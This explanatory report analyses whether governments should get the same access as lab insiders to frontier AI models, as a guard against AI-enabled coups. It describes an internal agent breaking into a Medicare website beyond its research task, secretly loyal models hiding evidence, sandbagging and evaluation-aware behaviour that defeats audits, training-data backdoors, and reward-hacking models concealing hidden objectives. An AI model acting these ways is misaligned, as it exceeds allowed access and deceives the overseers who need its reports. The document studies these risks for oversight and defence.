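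A plot that relies on secret loyalties needs a lead in AI only at the start, when insiders have to plant a loyalty that auditors with weaker AI can't find. The plot can still work if the lead disappears after armies have adopted the compromised systems. Davidson suggested that having 10% of the forces secretly loyal might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. To guard against this kind of plot, the government needs good access before it buys the systems. Late access would still have some value, because someone with a better test might find the loyalty years afterwards in a stored copy of the model. Davidson thought this risk of discovery might deter a company from planting one.

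A lead may not be enough by itself, either. Davidson told Filan that it was "a lot less clear" whether a president could stage a coup with exclusive access alone. A plotter would most obviously use a lead to get loyal systems into the army and government, by asking the AI for a political strategy or a way to hide the loyalties. Without such systems, the plotter would need something like automated factories producing new weapons, which assumes a great deal about what superintelligent AI could do. Davidson also expects a future army to use hundreds of different AI systems, with contractors and officials reviewing the designs, so a company might never be sure that it could control them all.

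Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, calling the number "very made up". The estimate covers coups by presidents as well as by companies. Government access to the labs' best internal models could reduce only the risk from companies, mostly in scenarios where one lab gets far ahead of the others. It might increase the risk from presidents.

The premise thus holds for only some plots. It is most convincing for hacking, secret weapons and planting hidden loyalties. In each case, a few people at a lab would know how to do something that nobody else could do or detect.

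### A company that outgrows the state

A lab might also become more powerful than the government without a plot. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility but don't analyze it or say how plausible it is. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI could earn trillions of dollars. If it kept growing faster than the rest of the economy, it could eventually buy most of the country's resources and effectively become the government. It might never use violence or break a law, so this wouldn't be a coup in the sense used here.

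How long this would take depends on the difference in growth rates. Let s be the company's present share of national output, g its yearly growth rate and r that of the rest of the economy. The company reaches half of national output after

t = ln((1 − s) / s) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + r)) years.

Suppose a company starts at 1% of output while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. If the company doubles in size every year, it reaches half of output in about seven years. If it grows by 30% a year, it takes about twenty. If its AI helps its customers so much that the rest of the economy grows by 20% a year, a company growing at 30% needs about 57 years. These growth rates are invented, and nobody knows whether a company could keep doubling for seven years, since it would need enormous amounts of land and power and a huge number of customers. But the result depends on how much faster the company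 grows than everyone else, which is why a monopoly on AI is so important to the argument.

Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why the law might be too slow to break up the company. Complex antitrust cases often last years, which is a large part of the seven years in the fastest example. In the United States, a monopoly is legal if the company hasn't behaved anti-competitively. Executives could hide the company's size in subsidiaries and in firms that their allies own, and lobbyists usually find it easier to delay a new law than to pass one. The government might also come to depend on the company's taxes. Davidson and colleagues compare this to oil-rich countries, whose governments can live off oil and have less need to please their citizens.

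Government access to the company's models would help a little. Officials could use them to trace the subsidiaries and prepare a lawsuit faster, although judges and legislators would still be slow. Access wouldn't do much to slow the company's growth, because its advantage would come from selling something nobody else could sell, and a government that used the model only for its own work wouldn't compete with it. Wider sharing could make a difference if it let other firms offer similar services, which would lower the company's growth rate and raise everyone else's. Taxes and competition law would do more to limit the company's growth than giving the National Security Agency a copy of the model.

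The lawful route could still end in violence. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a government tries to break up a company that has replaced its staff with AI and built a huge industrial base. The chief executive orders the company's robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. Officials with the same AI might foresee this and know how to build their own drones, but they would also need factories, and by then the company might own most of them.

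## Whether the government learns of the best model and gets it in time

In late 2026 the US government relied on the labs' cooperation to learn of a new best model and to get access to it before a better one replaced it. Its testing agreements with five companies and a newer framework for early access were all voluntary and tied to a planned release.

### Testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, runs the older arrangement. The Biden administration set up the office as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with it since 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and the department renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and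 OpenAI to fit President Trump's AI plan.

The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. Testing before release gives officials some knowledge of a model while insiders still have a lead. But it doesn't let officials use the model for their own work, and it misses any model the company doesn't plan to release.

Chris Fall became CAISI's director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly left under pressure four days into the job. In June, a U.S. senator wrote about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (U.S. Senate, 2026). Such an order would limit what Congress and the public know more than what the administration knows, because officials could still read unpublished findings.

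One government office may wait a long time to use a model that another has already tested. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview only around 10 June 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Anthropic's staff had been using the first version of Mythos since 24 February, and by 12 June the company was offering Mythos 5. So CISA, which has an obvious need for a model that is good at hacking, got one three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did, when Anthropic had a better one. CISA also still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

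### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the main federal policy on access to unreleased models. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to produce a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for AI companies. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the score a model must reach to count as a "covered frontier model".

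A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. It can also help choose those partners. Under the order, none of this can be read as a mandatory licence.

The wording affects how much of the insiders' lead the government can remove. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that hands over a model two days before its partners get it still meets the terms. The period is counted back from a planned release, so a company that has used a model for five months before planning a release has had a five-month lead, less whatever part of the 30 days it grants. But if a company gives a model to chosen partners well before the public, the period is counted back from the partners' access, which puts the government even further ahead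 of the public.

The order also makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, so a company could agree to let officials test a model but not use it for their own work. In the same order, Trump asked CISA to help agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models where appropriate. They could use these models in their work, but only for cyber defence, and the order doesn't guarantee when they would get them.

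The threshold is based only on hacking ability. A model that made a breakthrough in AI research or weapons design without improving at hacking might not be covered, although a lead in weapons design is among those that could help a plotter most. Keeping the threshold classified makes it harder for a company to tune a model to score just below it. However, officials may share their assessments with developers, who need some idea of the threshold to know which models to submit.

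### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. They went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Outsiders know about its contents mainly from what people who attended those meetings, or were briefed on them, told reporters.

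According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the company keeps, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government loses little from the exclusion of open models, because it can download them once they are published. But before a company such as Meta releases an open model, its staff could be using it while the framework doesn't cover it. Open models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones, so this gap will rarely involve the most capable model in the country.

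The guidance on timing matters more. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible and not to send early-stage ones. That makes sense for safety testing, since a model changes during its final training and testers want to examine what customers will get. But it is bad for parity, because only insiders have the model during the weeks the company spends preparing it for launch. An agency would get the model late and, unless the company also supplies a helpful-only version, with more refusals than the one the company's own researchers started with.

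During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. If the company's own staff had to use the model through the same system, the logs could show what a small group was doing with it. Logs that cover only the government's copy protect against leaks by officials but have no effect on company insiders.

The most surprising detail, that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, is similarly ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. It could also mean government employees, since the line appears beside the rules on secure storage and logging. Under Nolan's reading, this would be the only part of the framework that slows insiders down. They would have less access to the new model, or none, for up to 30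 days while officials worked with it, and the government might be ahead during that time.

But the month would come late. By the time a model is ready to launch, staff may have used it for two months, and the company would keep the results of that work, such as better training code or a half-trained successor. The limit would also apply only to the submitted model, so if the company had a newer one, its staff could switch to that. Limiting staff access from the day training ended would have a much larger effect.

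The review involves officials from across the administration. This makes it harder for a company to sway the outcome by winning over one person, but it may also leave no office responsible for noticing that a model is missing.

### What is known of the framework in operation

The framework seems to have formalised an existing practice, since Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that it would probably mirror evaluations already under way. By late August the NSA had a key role in the programme. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes that goal to the agency's deputy director, who did not name the companies taking part. Even if "all" includes internal models, the order gives the agency no power to insist on seeing them.

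Most of what has emerged since then comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress. A first batch of 132 pages arrived in mid-September. Marcus (2026) found almost nothing in it, as he reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

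The government then agreed to look for specific documents, but in a letter of 30 October it refused to hand them over. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* made the letter public in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index that came with the letter lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28, almost all emails, told labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release.

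The index shows that by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were treating at least one model as covered and approving who got it. So the government sometimes knows about a strong model before its release and has a say in who uses it next. The index doesn't show how long insiders had a model before officials got it, whether officials could use it for their own work, or whether any company withheld one.

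In August a letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for public standards on limiting access to models, and more than two dozen organisations on the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor. Most of these critics care about safety, fair competition or executive power, but the secrecy also prevents anyone outside the administration from checking whether its access is good enough to keep insiders honest. There are plausible reasons for some of the secrecy. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and knowing which models officials have could help someone plotting a power grab.

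### The undisclosed-models loophole

Soon after Trump signed the order, the America First Policy Institute identified its main weakness, which is that the framework's access and testing cover only models a company plans to release. A company could avoid both, perhaps unintentionally, by never planning to release a model or by slightly altering one it had already submitted. The institute's example of a company the framework doesn't reach is Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. It had never released a model, so the government had no visibility into it.

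The institute offers the government three options:

- Extend the voluntary framework to undisclosed models. The order already lets developers ask whether "model(s) under development" are covered, and agencies could interpret this as giving them access as soon as a model matches or beats the company's best.
- Require the same access from the top companies by order of the President, for agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury.
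- Require regular reports, or set up a voluntary system for them. These would cover benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to internal use, and weaknesses in the models and the systems that run them.

The August guidance went against the first option. The institute wanted officials to interpret the clause on models under development as giving them access to models inside the lab, but officials asked companies not to send early versions. The second option would fix the timing, but the order disclaims any authority for a mandatory permit, so the President would need another legal basis. Requiring companies to show the government a model is different from requiring a permit to build or sell it, but companies would probably see the first requirement as a step towards the second.

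The institute's stated reasons are theft, espionage and misuse by staff, not coups, and a proposal aimed at coups would differ somewhat. Its trigger would have to cover more than hacking and the biological weapons that the institute would add later, because a plotter might gain most from a model that excels at strategy or AI research. Executives would need closer attention than ordinary researchers. The reports on computing power would be unusually useful against insiders, because a large block of chips with no project attached is hard to explain, but the company would compile those figures itself.

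Suppose a lab puts a new best model into use every T days, and the government gets each one L days after the staff do. The government then has the lab's best model for a fraction 1 − L/T of the time, or never if L is larger than T. The table uses the two-and-a-half-month lead estimated earlier, about 75 days, and assumes public release and release to partners happen together.

| New best model every | Government gets it at release (L = 75) | 30 days before release (L = 45) | 10 days after staff (L = 10) |
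|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 17% | 50% | 89% |
| 60 days | 0% | 25% | 83% |
| 40 days | 0% | 0% | 75% |

Under the first assumption, a full 30 days of early access triples the time for which the government is level with the lab. At the fastest pace it achieves nothing by this measure, because the lab always has a newer model before the government gets the last one. The institute's rule holds up much better as the pace increases, because it starts from the lab's internal use. The measure is harsh, because it treats a slightly older model as no better than none, and a government that is always one small step behind may be nearly as well off as one that is level. The difference would matter only if the steps were large, as they would be if AI research sped up a great deal.

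### Legal duties that cover internal models

Concern about internal models predates the order. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, drew attention to the "privileged access" that people inside a company have to models it uses internally, and to the use of such models to automate AI research. Legislators have since written a few requirements that cover these models, but they give public authorities information but not access to the models.

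California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest in addressing internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the authorities. This could matter more than the summaries, since a worried employee may know about a model that the company left out of them.

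But SB 53 would miss many plots. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight; and models that escape their developers' control. If a chief executive personally directed a model in a cyberattack, that would be human oversight, so the definition would not cover the attack. The summaries also go to a state agency that mainly handles emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires and has no model of its own to check them against.

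In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing a threshold of training computation, or of it becoming clear that the model will pass it. This is the earliest warning in any of these arrangements, as it can come before training is finished. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may follow to show that they comply with the law, also requires a report on a model's risks by the time it goes on the market. The Commission can request access to a model, but only to evaluate it. Lawyers could dispute whether the law covers a model that a company only uses internally, because the law exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market. None of these rules gives American officials access to models or information about them.

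A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led framework. Nolan quotes one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, as arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The bill would change who in the government watches the labs and address some of the complaints about secrecy. Its effect on parity between the government and the labs would depend on whether companies had to report a model when they start using it internally or only when they release it.

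### Evaluators inside the labs

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a different way to see internal models: evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's. This is one of five elements that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants in legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic had already committed to giving evaluators this access in September and has since begun working with some of them.

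Requiring reports could still leave companies deciding what the government learns. Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside the company can learn of a model when the staff do, without waiting for someone to decide that it is worth reporting.

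GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators start with how the lab monitors its AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising an alarm. The alarm matters most to a government, because a quarterly report could appear up to three months after the events it describes, and the estimated lead is only about two and a half months. Checking monitoring and permissions would also reveal an executive's private exemption, provided that the evaluators could ask to see the executive's own account.

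Evaluators inside a lab don't give the government a model to use, however. They may know that the lab has a model far better than any outside it, while the officials they warn are still using an older one. They are also there at the company's invitation. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September, which Amodei says advocates similar steps across the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that its commitments are voluntary.

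### Scoring the arrangements

An agency could fall behind insiders for any of the five reasons described earlier: models that are never released, deployment lag, safeguards, limits on cost and use, and elicitation. The table compares four arrangements. "Required access" means the America First Policy Institute's option of requiring companies to hand over a model as soon as it matches their best.

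| Source of the gap | CAISI agreements | August framework | Required access | Evaluators inside labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models never released | Stays open | Stays open | Closes, if the model scores well on the hacking tests | Evaluators can see the model, but officials can't use it |
| Deployment lag | Shrinks, for testing | Shrinks by up to 30 days | Nearly closes | Closes for evaluators only |
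| Safeguards | Depends on the version supplied | May widen, because models arrive launch-ready | May shrink, because early versions refuse less | Depends on the evaluators' terms |
| Cost and use limits | Stays open | Unknown | Stays open | Stays open for the government |
| Elicitation | Little change | Helps with ordinary tasks, less with investigations | May widen at first, because early versions come with few tools | Evaluators can learn from staff, but officials may not |

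Required access would be most useful for closing the gaps that delay creates, but for now it is only a proposal. It wouldn't provide chips, and an agency that gets a model on its first day may struggle to run it because the company won't yet have built the infrastructure to use it efficiently. The existing framework provides a polished product that is easy to use, but insiders may be finished with it by then.

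The best combination would probably be required access on the first day, a helpful-only version, a reserved share of the lab's computing power, and evaluators inside the lab to check that the model handed over is its best. No US policy includes all four measures, and only the evaluators have got much beyond a proposal. Even this combination would struggle with a model known only to a few executives, who could withhold it from testing.

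### What the companies stand to lose

Giving the government a copy of a model's weights adds another place from which a spy could steal them, and the government has lost sensitive software before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, one of which was then used in the WannaCry attack that disrupted hospitals and companies around the world. The order calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, and the framework adds secure storage and logs, but logs only help identify a thief after the theft.

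One reply to the security objection is that officials can use a model without holding its weights, by running it on the lab's computers as customers do. GovAI argues that evaluators who work inside a company can get deeper access under stronger security controls than outside testers. But the lab could see what an agency asked the model, so an agency investigating a possible plot by executives might prefer its own copy, which would bring back the security objection. The America First Policy Institute answers instead that the weights are already a target. If a foreign government steals a model that American officials have never had, it gains better tools than the people defending against it. Government access wouldn't prevent that theft, but it would make it less damaging.

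Trade secrets are a second worry. Companies have already given the government confidential customer lists, which it cited as one reason for withholding the 28 messages about trusted partners. An official who uses an unreleased model learns what the company will sell next, and might later work for a competitor. But working access needn't reveal how the company trained the model, and the order provides for nondisclosure and limits on use. A company may worry less about a leak than about the government itself. Allen points out that the administration has retaliated against AI companies for limiting how their technology is used, and a company in that position won't want to show officials its plans early.

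Concern about delay has had the most influence on policy so far. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but abandoned it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). According to TNW, the revised order replaced a mandatory 90-day review with a voluntary 30-day one, and formal authority to evaluate models with collaboration.

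This objection is strong against a review that must finish before a company can release a model, but much weaker against access that starts the day the company's staff begin using the model, since nobody has to wait. The company would have one more user to serve, which would take chips and some engineers' time. But officials who see a model early can also object to it early. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who calls the present system a "de facto licensing regime". Companies that agree with him have a reason to show the government as little as possible until they are ready to launch.

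Limits on staff access would burden labs more. If a lab's researchers lose their best model for a month, research slows, and a lab that accepts this alone may fall behind its rivals. Amodei has nevertheless proposed that every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays would be this short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on the accuracy of the forecast behind them, but they suggest the burden would be moderate if every lab accepted it.

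Amodei wants labs to wait before using a new model for AI research, to slow down AI that improves itself. The wait would also help the government catch up if officials got the model on the day the wait began. They could spend those weeks testing the model, searching networks with it and learning what it does well before the lab used it to build the next one. But the wait covers only AI research, so an executive could still use the model for something else.

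## Detecting a power grab, and trusting the lab's model to help

If officials get a lab's best model on the same day as its staff, they can learn fairly well what it is capable of, and so what insiders might attempt. They would learn little from their copy about what insiders are doing with their own copies. Officials would also want to know whether anyone has tampered with the model, because if someone has, they would be relying on a tool they ought to suspect.

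### What using the model reveals

To learn how much the model could help a hacker, officials would pick a task whose result they can check, such as breaking into a test copy of the army's payroll system. They would ask for a helpful-only version, because refusals hide what a model can do. They would give it the right tools and let it use more and more computation until its results stopped improving. Then they would give the same task to the previous model and to human experts, to see how much the new model adds. If the new model gets in within an hour and neither the previous model nor the experts can do it in a week, the lab's insiders can probably use the new model to get in too.

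The officials also learn the route the model took, and they can close it. They would learn from a benchmark score in a briefing that the model was good at hacking, but not which of their own systems it could break into. They could run similar exercises for weapons design or political strategy, although it is harder to check whether a model's answers there are good.

With such tests, a government can more easily establish that a model is dangerous than that it isn't. If the model succeeds, insiders can do at least as much. If it fails, officials learn much less, because insiders may have more chips or a version with further training, or the model may be doing badly on purpose.

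### What insiders are doing with it

An agency with a copy of a lab's model would need other evidence to learn how the lab's chief executive uses it, because the weights hold no record of what other people have asked. If one chief executive used a model to draft speeches and another used an identical model to look for flaws in military robots, the agency would get the same answers from both copies.

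Usage logs are the most direct evidence, because they show who asked for what. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend tamper-proof logs, strict access controls and insider-threat programmes at AI companies to stop people from corrupting models. The same logs would help an investigator. A big lab produces far more logs than people can read, so the investigator would need a capable model to search them, and here working access does help in checking the lab's conduct. The larger difficulty is that the company keeps the logs. An executive exempt from monitoring wouldn't appear in them, which is why Davidson and colleagues want security that holds even against senior executives.

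Every request uses chips, so investigators could look for unlogged AI use by comparing the computation in the logs with what the data centres actually did, perhaps using electricity records from the power company. The comparison would need to be very precise. By Davidson and colleagues' rough estimate for 2030, described earlier, the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion AI copies at once. An investigator who could account for 99% of the chips might therefore miss between ten thousand and a hundred million copies, enough for a hidden workforce the size of a large government agency. The records also reveal little about purpose, since an executive can label a block of chips "safety research" and use it for anything.

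A whistleblower who has sat in a project's meetings may be able to tell the government why the project exists, which it can't learn from electricity bills. But as AI does more of the research, a plot needs fewer engineers, so the government would lose this source of information just as the danger grew. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI could develop weapons without any human workers who might report it.

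Part of a plot would happen outside the lab, where the government can look for evidence itself. Plotters might break into networks, pay intermediaries or order parts from factories. An agency with a model as good as the plotters' has a reasonable chance of spotting their break-ins, because it can search for the same weaknesses they would use. This is the strongest argument for parity as a way to detect plotters' conduct. But this kind of detection works only after the plot has left the lab, and only if the model reports its findings honestly.

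### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was supposed to be researching medical spending, and it tried the website after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. This was not a power grab, but it shows how long outsiders can wait to learn what a lab's internal AI has done. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

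| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
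| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

Several things went wrong, and each has a different remedy. OpenAI documented the breach only after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so better monitoring might have caught it sooner. The company then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia, a delay that a legal reporting deadline could have shortened. It sent the news to an address for tips from the public, and officials took nine days to pass it up to the prime minister's office, which the government could fix by itself.

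Giving Australian officials the same model would not have shortened any of these delays, but it might have prevented the breach. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. If officials had tested their own websites with a similar agent in the spring, they might have found that weakness first.

Eighty-three days is longer than the two and a half months by which Anthropic's insiders seem to be ahead of the public. With a delay that long, a government could learn what an internal model had done only after staff had moved on to a newer one. OpenAI had no plot to hide, though, and eventually emailed the Australians itself, which plotters would not do. But a plot would also last longer than one night and leave more traces.

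Another late disclosure concerned an incident in Germany. According to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, a Reuters story carried by Citizen Digital, OpenAI officials knew about the incident for weeks but discussed it publicly only after Reuters had reported it. At the time, they were dealing with the fallout from another breach, at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

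### How a secret loyalty could reach the government

Premise 4 of the argument for parity is that the model serves the government as faithfully as it serves insiders. This premise fails if the model has a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, uses the term "principal" for the person or group that such a model serves. The principal could be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company.

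*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, an online summary accompanying the position paper, describes loyalties that vary in how often they come into play and how much they leave to the model's judgement. At the narrow end, a model takes one fixed action when it meets one trigger, such as a password. Security researchers call this a backdoor. At the broad end, the model looks for chances to help its principal in every conversation and works out for itself what would help most. The broad kind would be far more useful to a plotter, because nobody can list in advance every situation that will arise in a coup.

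People have already tampered with models in simpler ways. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", who in 2025 got a backdoor into the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code that its developer used for training. They judged in June 2026 that models still lacked the intelligence, awareness of their situation and independence to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but might gain them soon. Nobody has shown a broad secret loyalty in a deployed model. The closest known case is xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, and if so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, which has to be deliberate.

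Davidson and colleagues describe how a loyalty could get from an executive's office to the government:

1. An executive has AI systems that openly obey them do most of the lab's research, with few people checking the work.
2. The executive tells these systems to make the next model secretly loyal. This is the riskiest step, because other models or the remaining human staff might notice and object.
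3. The lab starts using the new model to build later ones. It now helps to pass the loyalty on, and the executive needs fewer accomplices.
4. Each new generation inherits the loyalty, even if the lab adapts the models for very different uses.
5. The government gets the latest model, either as an ordinary customer or under an agreement meant to protect it from the lab's insiders.

Under an agreement for state parity, the government would ask for the model at step 5 and use it on its most sensitive work. Better terms of access would bring the model's loyalty into the government sooner and let it affect more.

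Suppose an agency asks the model to search 10,000 payments for signs of a plot, and 12 of them are part of one. A model loyal to the plotters could describe the other 9,988 correctly and pass over those 12. It would be right about 99.88% of the payments, so it would score very well on a general test of accuracy. The agency would be worse off than if it had never asked, because it would believe the payments had been properly checked.

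Governments already depend heavily on a few models. In August 2025 the US government signed agreements to use versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The foundation worries that a model could be "blind" to intelligence that would incriminate the person it favours, and that a few labs could influence many decisions by slightly altering many drafts. It also warns that officials who test a model could use that access to make it serve their own wishes, a danger from the government rather than the lab.

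### Models that do worse for outsiders

A model can also mislead officials by performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does this in tests, officials will underestimate the lab's insiders. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warns in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that underperformance could lead to wrong safety assessments and policy decisions. If the model also sandbags in ordinary use but gives its principal its full effort, the government could have the same weights as the insiders and still not have parity.

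The institute and its partners tested whether auditors could catch this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "red team" prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors. A "blue team" of three or four people had to tell the two groups apart.

After 160 hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. This was a single team and one set of difficult models, so the exact scores mean little, but they give no reason for confidence. The team did better in an easier trial game, but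 still missed one underperforming model.

Taylor and colleagues also found that training an underperforming model on a single correct example of a task restored its full ability on that task every time. The method was poor at detecting sandbagging, because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too. But an agency that wants good work from a model can train its copy this way and use the improved version without having to prove that the lab cheated.

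To restore the lost ability, officials would need the lab to let them train the model, which a customer's access may not include. They would also need an example of the right answer, because training on other tasks didn't restore the ability. A correct answer is easy to supply for a maths problem or a known software flaw, but much harder for "find out whether anyone at this company is planning a coup". Taylor and colleagues add that models which underperform in pursuit of their own goals may be harder to restore than the ones they built.

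Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which frontier models showed awareness of being evaluated and behaved differently as a result, and others in which models could adjust their performance to look like a weaker system. A secretly loyal model with these abilities could behave perfectly during an audit. Officials could make tests look more like real work, or run them on copies of real work, but a model that knows a lot about how governments operate will be hard to fool.

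### Relying on a lab's AI against that same AI

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that this kind of dependence could become hard to avoid. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, she writes, and people will similarly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Models can now find so many software weaknesses that developers need models to fix them in time. Auditors may need AI to catch fraud committed with AI, and armies may need it to face other armies that use it.

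This problem would be manageable if there were several equally good suppliers. For the past couple of years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability, and every other model might be useless against the leader's. Using Anthropic's model as an example, Cotra writes that people might have only Claude to defend them against Claude.

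If that AI were loyal to the company or its chief executive, the police and the army would in effect depend on double agents. Giving the government the lab's best model would let the double agents in. Cotra says her scenario depends on fast progress, and her remedies involve the public and the law as well as government access. The scenario matters for premise 4 because, as the lab's lead grows, the government needs this particular model more and has fewer other models to check it with.

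### Whether auditors can find a hidden objective

An alignment audit is an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. The best-known experiment on such audits is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model using a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The reward model had flaws that the model could exploit, as *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes. The model came to aim for high scores instead of good answers, and the researchers also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams of auditors, who didn't know the objective, then tried to find it.

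*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The difference was their access. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model, like most outside auditors.

This is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective when they have deep access. It is weaker evidence that they need such access, because only one team worked without it, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The hidden objective also wasn't a loyalty to anyone, and someone who plants a loyalty would have more reason to hide it well than researchers running an exercise.

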